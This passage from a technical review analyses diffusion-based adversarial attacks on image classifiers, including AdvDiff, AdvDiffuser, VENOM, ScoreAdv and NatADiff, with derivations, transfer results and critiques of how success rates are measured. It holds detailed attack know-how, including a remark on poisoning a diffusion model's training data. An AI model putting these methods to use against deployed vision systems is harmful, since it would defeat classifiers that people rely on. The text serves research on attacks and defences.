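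In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, ObjectAdv's misclassification rate averaged 45% over the five black-box classifiers, well below DiffAttack's 62% and ACA's 59%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the other two methods scored higher because they distorted the images. They recomputed the rates with a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB, which allows a root mean square change of at most about 20 on the 0–255 scale. ObjectAdv's rate then fell to 41%, DiffAttack's to 33% and ACA's to 7%. The white-box rates fell just as sharply, which suggests that images below this minimum were counted as failed attacks.

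The filter penalizes ACA heavily because it measures pixel differences rather than realism. A plausible new sky colour counts against an image as much as a mangled bird does, so attacks that copy the background have an advantage. When Zhao and colleagues filtered by FID instead, ACA kept 44%, almost the same as ObjectAdv's 45%.

### Latent attacks with a target

All the rates so far count any wrong label as a success. ACA, IDATA, HAM and ObjectAdv have untargeted objectives, and their main experiments test only untargeted attacks. ObjectAdv comes closest to targeting a class because its second prompt names one, but its classifier loss only pushes the prediction away from the true class, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often victim models predict the named class. Jiang and colleagues cover targeted attacks in an appendix as an extension of APA, but their main results are misclassification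 rates.

Dai and colleagues' remark that the diffusion attacks before AdvDiff were all untargeted is thus fair to DiffAttack and ACA as designed. It does not quite hold for the second version of the DiffAttack paper, in which Chen and colleagues ran a small targeted test. They took the target classes that come with the dataset, used VGG-19 as the surrogate, and dropped the attention term. The surrogate assigned 61.4% of the images to the target class. On ten other networks the average target hit rate was 0.1%. Five pixel-limited attacks did about as badly on those networks, with 0.1% to 0.6%, although they hit the target on the surrogate 91% to almost 100% of the time. (Chen and colleagues define their success rate as 100% minus accuracy, which would count any error. But the networks already misclassify about 11% of untouched photographs, so values this low can only be target hits.)

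Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the target hit rate to 99.8% on the surrogate and 3.7% on the other networks. It also worsened image quality, nearly doubling the FID from 74.7 to 147.2, and Chen and colleagues doubt that success means much when quality drops this far.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests why a target makes transfer so much harder. Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they pushed images away from the true class and toward the class the surrogate already ranked second, which is far easier to reach than an unrelated class. Adding this target raised the surrogate's misclassification rate from 86.1% to 90.9% but lowered the rate on the other networks from 34.6% to 29.6%. They attribute this to a smaller search space, since an attack that has to end at particular classes can no longer use whichever error is easiest to reach.

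## How can a classifier steer the denoising process toward a target class?

An attacker who generates the tiger from noise can steer it toward the target class with *adversarial guidance*. After each denoising step, the attacker runs the surrogate on the partly denoised image, finds the direction that makes "toilet paper" more probable, and shifts the image a little that way before the next step. The gradient never passes through the denoising network, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. This takes less computation than the latent attacks on photographs, which look for a single change to the latent code and need to backpropagate through every later denoising step to get an exact gradient. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv among the attacks that use adversarial guidance.

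### The AdvDiff update

In AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues use classifier-free guidance to draw the true class $y$ and the surrogate's gradient to push toward the target class $\tilde y$. An ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2$ around a mean $\mu$, which the diffusion model predicts from $x_t$ and $y$. The attack wants a sample $x^*_{t-1}$ that the surrogate also assigns to $\tilde y$. By Bayes' rule,

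$$p(x^*_{t-1} \mid x_t, \tilde y) = \frac{p_s(\tilde y \mid x^*_{t-1})\; p(x^*_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_s(\tilde y \mid x_t)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $x^*_{t-1}$. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\log p(x^*_{t-1} \mid x_t, \tilde y) = -\frac{\|x^*_{t-1} - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \log p_s(\tilde y \mid x^*_{t-1}) + \text{const}.$$

The second term contains a whole neural network, so nobody can sample from this distribution directly. But when $\sigma_t$ is small, $x^*_{t-1}$ lies close to $\mu$, and a first-order expansion around $\mu$ should be accurate enough:

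$$\log p_s(\tilde y \mid x^*_{t-1}) \approx \log p_s(\tilde y \mid \mu) + (x^*_{t-1} - \mu)\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_\mu \log p_s(\tilde y \mid \mu).$$

Completing the square then gives

$$-\frac{\|x^*_{t-1} - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x^*_{t-1} - \mu)\cdot g = -\frac{\|x^*_{t-1} - \mu - \sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\sigma_t^2\|g\|^2}{2}.$$

The last term is a constant. The result is therefore a Gaussian with the same variance as before and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. Dai and colleagues multiply the shift by a strength $s$ (a plain number, unrelated to the subscript in $p_s$). They also compute the gradient at the sample the model has just drawn instead of at $\mu$, on the assumption that the two are close:

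$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_x \log p_s(\tilde y \mid x)\,\big|_{x = x_{t-1}}.$$

Apart from the choice of class, this is ordinary classifier guidance.

Suppose the image were a single number, with a variance of 0.04 at some step, and the gradient there were 5. With $s = 1$, the shift is $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$, which is one standard deviation. Random noise alone often moves the sample that far, so the denoiser can still handle the result. The log-probability of the target rises by about $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, which multiplies the probability by 2.7. If "toilet paper" started at 0.00001, about eleven such steps would bring it to one half if the gradient stayed at 5.

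The shift is $s\sigma_t g$ standard deviations, so it shrinks as the noise decreases. At a later step with $\sigma_t = 0.02$, the same gradient moves the sample by 0.002, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This limits the marks that guidance can leave on an almost finished image, when few denoising steps remain to smooth them out.

The derivation also assumes that the surrogate classifier's output is meaningful on noisy images, which is not true early in generation. Dai and colleagues found guidance ineffective at that stage, and their ImageNet settings appear to apply it only in the final fifth of the denoising schedule, when the layout is already fixed. That may be why most of the change in their mushroom example lies along the mushroom's contour.

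There is a further complication with DDIM, the sampler they use for ImageNet. It adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t = 0$ and the update above would do nothing. AdvDiff then puts the gradient into the predicted noise instead, as in the noise form of classifier guidance. In the DDIM step, this moves $x_{t-1}$ by $C_t$ times the gradient, with

$$C_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right].$$

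This coefficient is positive and approaches zero at the end of generation, so it has the same role as $\sigma_t^2$. The strength $s$ multiplies it as before.

### Changing the starting noise

AdvDiff's second update acts between runs. When a full run has produced a finished image $x_0$, the attack computes the surrogate's gradient on that image and adds it to the starting noise:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p_s(\tilde y \mid x_0).$$

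Here $a$ is a second strength parameter and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the noise the forward process has added by step $T$, which is close to 1. The diffusion model then generates a new image from the altered noise, again with guidance at each step. The attack makes $N$ runs and keeps an image only if the surrogate classifies it as $\tilde y$. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues use 200 denoising steps per run, $N = 5$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$.

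They also justify this update with Bayes' rule, applied to the forward process and expanded around $x_T = x_0$. The argument is much weaker here because $x_T$ is nearly pure noise and far from $x_0$. In effect, the attack takes a gradient at the finished image and applies it unchanged to the noise, as ACA's skip gradient does. The update makes more sense as a heuristic that leaves a faint trace of the target in the starting noise. In the ablation, more runs raised the success rate but lowered image quality, and guidance during denoising already succeeded most of the time without them. Setting $s$ to 10 gave the images noisy textures, and setting $a$ to 10 made the whole image noisy.

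### AdvDiffuser and projected gradient steps

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also intervenes at every denoising step, but with projected gradient descent on the predicted image. A class activation map, which shows the regions a classifier relies on, directs the changes to less important parts of the picture. AdvDiffuser can start from noise or from a reference photograph. It fooled the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, nearly 100% of the time. But the attack steers toward the errors of one particular classifier, so this result is not evidence of transfer.

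A standard PGD step moves every colour value by the same amount, regardless of the size of the gradient there. If the step size also stays constant throughout denoising, a step of 0.05 is a quarter of a standard deviation when $\sigma_t = 0.2$ but two and a half standard deviations when $\sigma_t = 0.02$. Dai and colleagues add that the denoiser removes such changes as noise, so the attacker has to use larger steps, which degrades the images.

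Their measurements support this, though less strongly than they suggest. On ImageNet, the unattacked diffusion model had an FID of 12.3, AdvDiff 16.2 and AdvDiffuser 26.8. But AdvDiffuser was untargeted in this test, and the untargeted version of AdvDiff had an FID of 22.8. The two kinds of guidance therefore differ by 4 points when both attacks are untargeted. Dai and colleagues also had to write their own implementation of AdvDiffuser.

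Computing the extra gradient at each step also takes time. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) avoids this step by training a new diffusion model on images that an attacker has already altered, so that ordinary sampling produces adversarial images. The drop in classifier accuracy was proportional to the fraction of altered training images. An attacker who poisoned part of a training set could therefore make someone else's model generate adversarial images.

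*SemDiff* (2025) shows visible local marks in images from AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser, and its own method adjusts the strength of meaningful attributes. *DPAC* (2025) keeps AdvDiff's guidance but removes the part of the gradient that points along the score, much as HAM does when it edits photographs. A small step along the remaining gradient leaves the image's probability unchanged to first order.

### AdvDiff's transfer with and without a target

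Dai and colleagues tested two versions of AdvDiff. The untargeted version replaces the gradient toward $\tilde y$ with $-\nabla \log p_s(y \mid x_{t-1})$, which pushes the image away from the true class. In the table, ResNet-50 is the surrogate and every success rate is a misclassification rate. AutoAttack combines strong attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, here to 8/255.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | FID |
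|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 22.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 26.8 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 21.1% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 20.5 |
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.3% | 26.5 |

When given a target class, AdvDiff almost always fools its surrogate classifier, but its images transfer poorly to other classifiers. ResNet-152, a deeper network with the same design as the surrogate, misclassified only a fifth of them, a smaller share than for AutoAttack's images. Some of those errors probably weren't caused by the attack, since classifiers also misclassify ordinary generated images. BEiT, a transformer, misclassified 69% to 82% of the images from each generative attack tested. This seems to reflect difficulty with generated images more than successful transfer.

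The rate at which the victim classifiers output the target class $\tilde y$ is unknown. The algorithm discards any image that ResNet-50 does not assign to $\tilde y$, so the white-box target hit rate should be close to 99.8%. For the other networks, the misclassification rate is only an upper limit on the target hit rate.

Dai and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences between networks' decision boundaries. Guidance moves the image across ResNet-50's boundary with $\tilde y$, but another network may have no boundary with that class nearby. They suggest that the gradient away from the true class varies much less between networks. This fits the maps by Liu and colleagues, in which the true class's region ended in similar places for all five networks, but the classes beyond it differed. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) makes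 a similar argument against surrogates in general and favors attacks that query the victim. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) queries the victim during denoising, so it fits each image to one victim and doesn't need transfer.

The comparison between AdvDiff's two versions is not quite fair, because the untargeted images are visibly worse. Their LPIPS is 0.14 against 0.03, and the share of images that look realistic by an automatic measure falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Dai and colleagues explain that sampling away from a class does not follow the normal diffusion process. There is also a direct conflict, since the diffusion model pushes the image toward a tiger while the surrogate's gradient pushes it away from whatever makes it one. So the untargeted version's higher transfer could come from dropping the target, from the larger change, or from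 both. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) ran the untargeted version themselves in *VENOM*, and left its images out as invalid because they were so degraded.

The pattern was the same after purification, in which a diffusion model cleans the images. ResNet-50 still misclassified 41.6% of the targeted images and 75.2% of the untargeted ones, compared with 22.2% of those made with AutoAttack.

The only human check covered handwritten digits, not ImageNet. Twenty people looked for images that had visibly changed class, and they flagged 425 of 1,000 cases for Song and colleagues' GAN attack and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. About one AdvDiff digit in ten is therefore arguably not an attack, because the classifier's answer agrees with what people see. Digits are an especially hard case because each image has only 28×28 grey pixels.

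Dai and colleagues also used digits to test adversarial training as a defence. A normally trained ResNet-18 classified 7.9% of AdvDiff's images correctly. Training on pixel-limited attacks raised this to 13.5%, and training on AdvDiff's images raised it to about 32%. They think the defence works less well than usual because an attacker can generate endless images from new starting noise.

### VENOM

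VENOM uses the same kind of guidance in Stable Diffusion, so the attacker can describe the picture in words and name a separate target class. If the attacker doesn't name one, VENOM targets the class that the surrogate classifier ranks highest after the true one. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues made two changes to prevent the distorted pictures that earlier attacks often produced when starting from noise.

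One is momentum. VENOM adds a running average of the gradients to the latent code in place of the latest gradient alone:

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\, v_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the surrogate's gradient toward $\tilde y$ at the current step and $v_{t+1}$ is the average from the step before. They set $\beta = 0.5$. If three gradients in a row are 4, −4 and 4, the averages are 4, 0 and 2, so pushes that contradict each other mostly cancel. Three gradients of 4 give 4 each time.

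The other is a switch that stops the guidance as soon as the surrogate assigns the decoded image to $\tilde y$, and restarts it if later denoising undoes the misclassification. If two complete attempts fail, the guidance stays on. VENOM's update has no factor of $\sigma_t^2$ to weaken the guidance as the noise fades, so without the switch nothing would protect the nearly finished image.

To test images made from noise, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues dropped ambiguous ImageNet labels such as "drake" and generated five images for each of the 466 that remained. They also rebuilt AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser on Stable Diffusion so that every attack started from the same noise and prompts. Without momentum or the switch, VENOM's FID was 36.1. Momentum alone lowered it to 32.5, the switch alone to 15.1, and the two together to 14.5. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the switch, which controls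 when the guidance stops. Success on the surrogate, ResNet-50, stayed around 99% in all four configurations.

VENOM's images transferred less well than the rebuilt AdvDiff's, fooling Inception-v3 50.4% of the time against 60.7%, and ViT 35.0% against 42.5%. (These also appear to be misclassification rates.) Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues argue that the other attacks score higher because they corrupt the images, and that a fair comparison would need people to remove the corrupted ones. They did not do this, and they consider only the white-box rates reliable. The switch may also reduce transfer, since it stops the attack when the image has barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary.

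Another reason for caution is that, in the paper's own tests, ResNet-50 classified only 72% of the unattacked images correctly, even after ambiguous labels were removed. At a misclassification rate of 35%, the attack may therefore have caused very few of the errors. The white-box rate for the paper's version of AdvDiffuser was 31.4%, hardly more than the 28% error rate with no attack.

Starting from photographs avoids most of this. VENOM inverts the photograph and then denoises with guidance, and the results looked almost identical to the originals for every attack tested. Targeted VENOM fooled Inception-v3 with 45.8% of its images and ViT with 17.2%. An untargeted version reached 71.0% and 40.6%, although both versions had the same 98.7% success rate on the surrogate. Image quality fell here too, but LPIPS rose only from 0.14 to 0.19, a far smaller difference than between the two versions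 of AdvDiff. This makes it more plausible that the target itself reduces transfer. DiffAttack, which is also untargeted, reached 70.8% and 50.4% in the same test.

### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025; AAAI 2026) keeps both of AdvDiff's updates almost unchanged and adds a way to make the generated image resemble a particular photograph without inverting the photograph.

The attack first uses ScoreCAM to make a map $m$ of the regions that matter for the true class. ScoreCAM takes a classifier's internal activation maps, enlarges each to the size of the photograph and scales its values to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the photograph by each map in turn and records the classifier's score for that class. The map $m$ is a weighted sum of the activation maps, with higher weights for those that keep the score high. Because ScoreCAM uses no gradients, it avoids the instability of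 older saliency methods.

At every denoising step, ScoreAdv adds noise to the photograph until it matches the noise level of the generated image, and then blends the two:

$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot \tilde x_{t-1} + m \odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the image after adversarial guidance, $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$ is the noisy photograph, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A guidance shift of 0.2 shrinks to 0.02 where the map is 0.9, as it might be on the tiger's face, but only to 0.18 where the map is 0.1, as in the grass behind it. The photograph thus supplies most of the tiger, and the attack mainly changes the surroundings, much as in AdvDiffuser.

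Huang and Tang also attack face recognition, where the target is a photograph of another person. Here they compute the gradient on the estimated clean image, because recognition models learn from clean photographs. The same reasoning applies to ImageNet classifiers, but for those Huang and Tang use the noisy sample, as AdvDiff does. On one face dataset, with IR152 as the surrogate model, ScoreAdv succeeded against FaceNet 83.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the next best attack.

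The ImageNet experiments use 1,000 validation photographs and a pretrained diffusion model from OpenAI, with $T = 1000$ steps, $N = 3$ runs, a guidance strength of 0.3 and a starting-noise strength of 0.8. Each image therefore takes 3,000 denoising steps, compared with 1,000 for AdvDiff. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate was 97.6% in the white-box setting and averaged 51.2% across nine black-box networks. The black-box rates ranged from 40.1% on ViT-B to 65.3% on one of the two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Huang and Tang measured a black-box average of 49.7% for AdvDiff, far above Dai and colleagues' own figures for the targeted version.

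It is unclear whether the 51.2% is a rate of target hits or of any misclassification. Huang and Tang define success as reaching $\tilde y$ and present the results as targeted. But their table also includes DiffAttack, which is untargeted, and reports 41.4% for plain PGD on a Mixer, while earlier tests of targeted pixel-limited attacks on other networks found target hit rates near zero. The numbers look like misclassification rates, and they need checking before anyone cites them as target hit rates.

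ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff also depends heavily on the two Mixers. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv's black-box average was 50.9% and AdvDiff's was 43.7%. Without the Mixers, the averages would be 42.5% and 39.8%.

ScoreAdv's images were slightly closer to the photographs than AdvDiffuser's, with an LPIPS of 0.124 against 0.137 and an FID of 44.9 against 45.4. Huang and Tang left AdvDiff out of this comparison. Replacing ScoreCAM with the older GradCAM raised the FID to 56.8 and lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 from 46.7% to 43.1%, so the choice of map matters. Huang and Tang did not try the attack without a map, which would have shown how much the photograph contributes.

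## Does adding visible features of the target class improve transfer?

Adversarial guidance almost always fools the surrogate, but the resulting images transfer poorly. Collins and colleagues think this is because the guidance barely changes what the picture shows. When they generated images in Stable Diffusion with and without it, the difference looked like a pixel-limited perturbation. On this view, a tiger image guided toward "toilet paper" is an ordinary generated tiger plus a faint pattern that happens to make ResNet-50 output that label, and there is little reason to expect another network to respond to the pattern in the same way. NatADiff is instead designed to draw some features of the target class into the picture, in the hope that many classifiers will respond to them.

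### A faint pattern tuned to the surrogate

Pixel-limited adversarial images often lie very close to ordinary photographs. During guided generation, the diffusion model pulls the image toward realistic pictures, while the surrogate's gradient pushes it toward the nearest picture that the surrogate assigns to the target class. If the image shows a tiger and the target class is toilet paper, that picture is usually the same tiger with a small perturbation and no visible resemblance to toilet paper. The image can end up there and still look realistic.

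Simple image transforms often disrupt such perturbations. Collins and colleagues therefore gave each classifier cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of every image and averaged the class probabilities. The table shows misclassification rates for images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "Plain guidance" is Collins and colleagues' own version of AdvDiff's guidance in Stable Diffusion. The target classes here are random for both plain guidance and NatADiff.

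| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with transforms | Eight other networks | Eight others with transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 79.4% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Plain guidance | 99.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% | 30.4% |
| NatADiff | 96.9% | 85.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |

After the transforms, plain guidance fools its own surrogate, ResNet-50, barely more often than it fools the other networks. Most of its success on ResNet-50 therefore came from something that a crop or a small rotation destroys, as expected from the diagnosis. NatADiff's success rate falls by only 11 points.

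The test is weaker evidence for NatADiff's own approach because NatADiff averages the surrogate's output over image transforms while it makes the picture. The test therefore partly measures what the attack already optimises. AutoAttack's results also show that images can survive transforms without transferring well. Its images still fool ResNet-50 79.4% of the time after the transforms, but the other networks misclassify them only slightly more often than untouched photographs.

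Another, simpler reason the pattern is faint may be that plain guidance started too late. It acted only during the last 200 of 1,000 timesteps, when it could add little more than texture, while NatADiff's guidance started at timestep 700.

### Why an ordinary classifier gives misleading gradients

The idea that such gradients mislead comes from research on *training-free guidance*, which steers a diffusion model with an off-the-shelf network trained only on clean images. This research aims to produce the requested picture rather than to fool a classifier. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, used ResNet-50 to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird". They plotted the classifier's loss during one successful run and one failed run. In both, the loss fluctuated early on and then dropped quickly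 to a low level. ResNet-50 therefore classified the failed picture as an indigo bird, although the guidance had not produced the bird.

Shen and colleagues left out the diffusion model to see what a classifier's gradients contain. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward the class "cock" or "goldfinch". The result resembled the bird when the classifier had been trained on noisy images, but not when it was an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained network gave the most recognisable birds.

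They also show mathematically why training on noise helps. Suppose the classifier's loss $\ell$ never exceeds $C$ in size, and let $\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)]$ be its average over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. A classifier trained on noisy images behaves roughly like this average. In any direction $u$ of length 1, its slope is

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,(u\cdot\epsilon)\big] \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\epsilon| = \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

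This limit holds however jagged $\ell$ is. With $C = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope is at most 16, so a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the loss by at most 0.16. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, and a tiny perturbation can change its loss a lot. The protection weakens as $\sigma$ shrinks during generation, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ the limit on the slope is about 800.

Ordinary classifiers can also give poor guidance because they were not trained on noisy images. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) trained two small classifiers on synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball, one with clean images and one with noisy ones. The clean-trained classifier was right 99.2% of the time on clean pictures but only 26.7% of the time on noisy ones, about the same as guessing. When it was used for guidance, its gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles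 to each other, as random directions would be. It classified only 15.6% of the resulting pictures as the requested class, compared with 96.9% for the noise-trained classifier.

This guidance did not fool even the classifier that supplied it, so the experiment shows that the gradients were uninformative, not that they produced hidden perturbations. Vaeth and colleagues used a similar remedy, though. Giving the classifier the estimated clean image raised the success rate to 39.1%, and adding ADAM, an optimiser that smooths the gradients over time, raised it to 85.9%. ADAM alone had no effect, because smoothing nearly random gradients doesn't make them informative.

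### How NatADiff changes the guidance

NatADiff also computes the surrogate's gradient on the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$. This does more than spare the surrogate from noisy inputs. The gradient has to pass back through the denoiser, and an identity in Shen and colleagues' proofs shows what happens to it there:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0) \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\,\ell(\hat x_0).$$

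The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ differ. Suppose their stripes have a variance of 0.04 and their pixel-level speckle has a variance of 0.0001. If the classifier's gradient is 1 for the stripes and 10 for the speckle, multiplying by the variances gives guidance of 0.04 for the stripes and 0.001 for the speckle. The denoiser has turned a gradient dominated by speckle into one dominated by stripes. This advantage shrinks late in generation, because only fine detail is still undecided.

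The next change is averaging over image transforms. Shen and colleagues wanted the smoothing that noise provides, but for a high-dimensional image it would take far too many noisy copies to estimate the average. They used ten varied transforms instead, such as shifts, changes of size and colour, and cut-out patches. In their gradient experiment, ResNet-50's gradients then began to show the colour and shape of the bird. Collins and colleagues adopted the technique with one modification. Averaging log-probabilities was numerically unstable, so they average the raw class scores $h$ over $m$ transforms $\mathcal{T}_i$ and then compute the gradient:

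$$g = \nabla_{z_t} \log \mathrm{softmax}_{\tilde y}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h\big(\mathcal{T}_i(\hat x_0)\big)\Big).$$

For example, a faint pattern might raise the "toilet paper" score by 8, but only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters. If that happens for one transform in ten, the pattern raises the average score by 0.8. A white, rolled-up shape that raises the score by 3 wherever it appears would raise the average by 3, so averaging makes the gradient favour the shape.

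*Gradient normalisation* divides $g$ by its length, so that only its direction matters. An ordinary classifier's gradient can be tiny at one step and huge at the next, so without normalisation a single strength $s$ can't suit both. Vaeth and colleagues did something similar so they could use the same strength for every classifier.

*Time-travel sampling* gives the diffusion model more chances to repair what the guidance has done. After a step from noise level $t$ down to $t-1$, it adds noise to return to level $t$,

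$$z_t = a\,z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad a^2 = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1},$$

and denoises again. NatADiff performs each step five times between timesteps 800 and 500. With a schedule of 200 steps, this means about 440 denoising steps per image.

Shen and colleagues explain why this helps. Adding independent Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to two images $2\sigma$ apart gives two distributions with a total variation distance of 0.68, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the images are only $0.2\sigma$ apart, the distance is 0.08. Noise thus hides small deviations, and the denoiser can then replace them with something more realistic. They also prove that each repetition brings the samples closer to the right distribution, apart from an error caused by the finite number of steps. But the guaranteed improvement depends on the size of the whole image relative to the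 added noise, and is practically zero for real images. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how much it helps in practice.

### Boundary guidance

In early experiments, the improved gradient alone did not lead to anything like a natural adversarial image. Collins and colleagues suspect that the transforms remove the adversarial images close to the realistic ones, so unless generation happens to start near a natural error, the gradient pushes the picture away from realistic images altogether. Boundary guidance addresses this with a second prompt. For the tiger, the prompts are "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". Each defines a direction relative to the model's prediction without a prompt:

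$$v_y = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t), \qquad v_{y\cap\tilde y} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y\cap\tilde y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t).$$

The sampler then uses the noise prediction

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_y + \rho\mu\, v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The first term produces a plausible image of anything. The second pulls it toward a tiger, and the third toward a picture with features of both a tiger and toilet paper. The last term is the surrogate's gradient toward "toilet paper". The *boundary strength* $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how the text guidance is split between the two prompts. At $\mu = 0$ the second prompt has no effect.

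Collins and colleagues set $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, which gives weights of 6 for the "tiger" prompt and 1.5 for the combined prompt. Suppose the "tiger" prompt pulls toward stripes with a strength of 1 and toward a white roll with a strength of 0, and the combined prompt pulls toward stripes with a strength of 0.6 and toward the roll with a strength of 0.5. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.2 then lowers the total pull toward stripes from 7.5 to $6 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 0.6 = 6.9$ and raises the pull toward the roll from 0 to 0.75. At $\mu = 0.5$, the pull would be 6.0 toward stripes and about 1.9 toward the roll.

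The combined prompt doesn't use a classifier, so any features it adds come from what Stable Diffusion has learned about toilet paper rather than from peculiarities of ResNet-50. This is the main reason to expect them to transfer. Natural errors, such as the school bus that ResNet-50 labels a snowplow, inspired the approach. However, the formula is a heuristic, like classifier-free guidance with a high weight, and it may not sample from images on the border between two classes.

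NatADiff makes up to five attempts per image. If the surrogate doesn't output $\tilde y$, the next attempt uses a higher $s$.

To check the method, Collins and colleagues projected ResNet-50's internal features for images from 12 pairs of classes onto a plane. NatADiff's images formed clusters between the photographs of the true class and those of the target, as the researchers had hoped. The same plot with features from a different network would be better evidence, because ResNet-50 was also the surrogate, and the attack had pushed the images toward the target in that network.

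### Transfer to other classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-H as surrogates, with 2,000 images per run. The victims were nine networks: the three surrogates, ResNet-152, two adversarially trained networks (a ResNet and an Inception), and three more transformers (Max-ViT, Swin-B and DeiT).

Each image had either a random target class or one selected by *similarity targeting*. This uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that represents text and images as vectors in a shared space. If $c(k)$ is the vector for the name of class $k$, the target is the class whose name is closest to that of the true class:

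$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{k \neq y}\; \frac{c(y)\cdot c(k)}{\|c(y)\|_2\,\|c(k)\|_2}.$$

Collins and colleagues call this the untargeted version because the attacker doesn't choose the class, but the guidance still pushes toward one particular class. They count any misclassification as a success, whatever the target. The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Target class | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Average of the other eight | Average of all nine |
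|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | none | 78.8% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Plain guidance | random | 99.6% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Plain guidance | similar | 99.9% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| NatADiff | random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 56.8% |
| NatADiff | similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 68.2% |

NatADiff transfers much better than plain guidance with both random and similar targets. Its lead over ACA is less clear, because the average over all nine networks includes the surrogate, on which ACA does poorly. On the other eight, NatADiff with random targets is ahead by only two points, and with Inception-v3 as the surrogate it is slightly behind (49.8% against 50.3%). ACA had the easier task, since it didn't need to reach any particular class. With similar targets, NatADiff leads ACA by 13 to 16 points for all three surrogates.

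(With ViT-H as the surrogate, random targets did better than similar ones, but Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible artifacts.)

A more serious problem is that the two attacks start from different kinds of images. ACA alters photographs, and the nine networks misclassify only 5.7% of the unaltered ones. NatADiff generates its images from a prompt, and Collins and colleagues don't report how often the networks misclassify generated images with no attack. The rate is probably around 30%. In VENOM's tests, ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of unattacked Stable Diffusion images. The other networks also misclassify 31% to 34% of the images made by plain guidance with random targets, whichever surrogate it uses, as one would expect if most of those errors had nothing to do with the surrogate.

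If 30% is about right, NatADiff with random targets adds roughly 22 points to the black-box error rate, ACA adds 44, and plain guidance with random targets hardly transfers. The comparison between NatADiff and plain guidance is more reliable because both use the same diffusion model and similar prompts.

Similarity targeting raises the black-box rate by 7.5 points for plain guidance and by 12.5 for NatADiff. NatADiff probably gains more because it's easier to blend two similar animals than a tiger and a roll of paper. But these errors also matter less, since the most similar ImageNet class is often another breed of dog. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may make the attack seem less severe, and suggest letting the attacker choose from a ranked list of similar classes.

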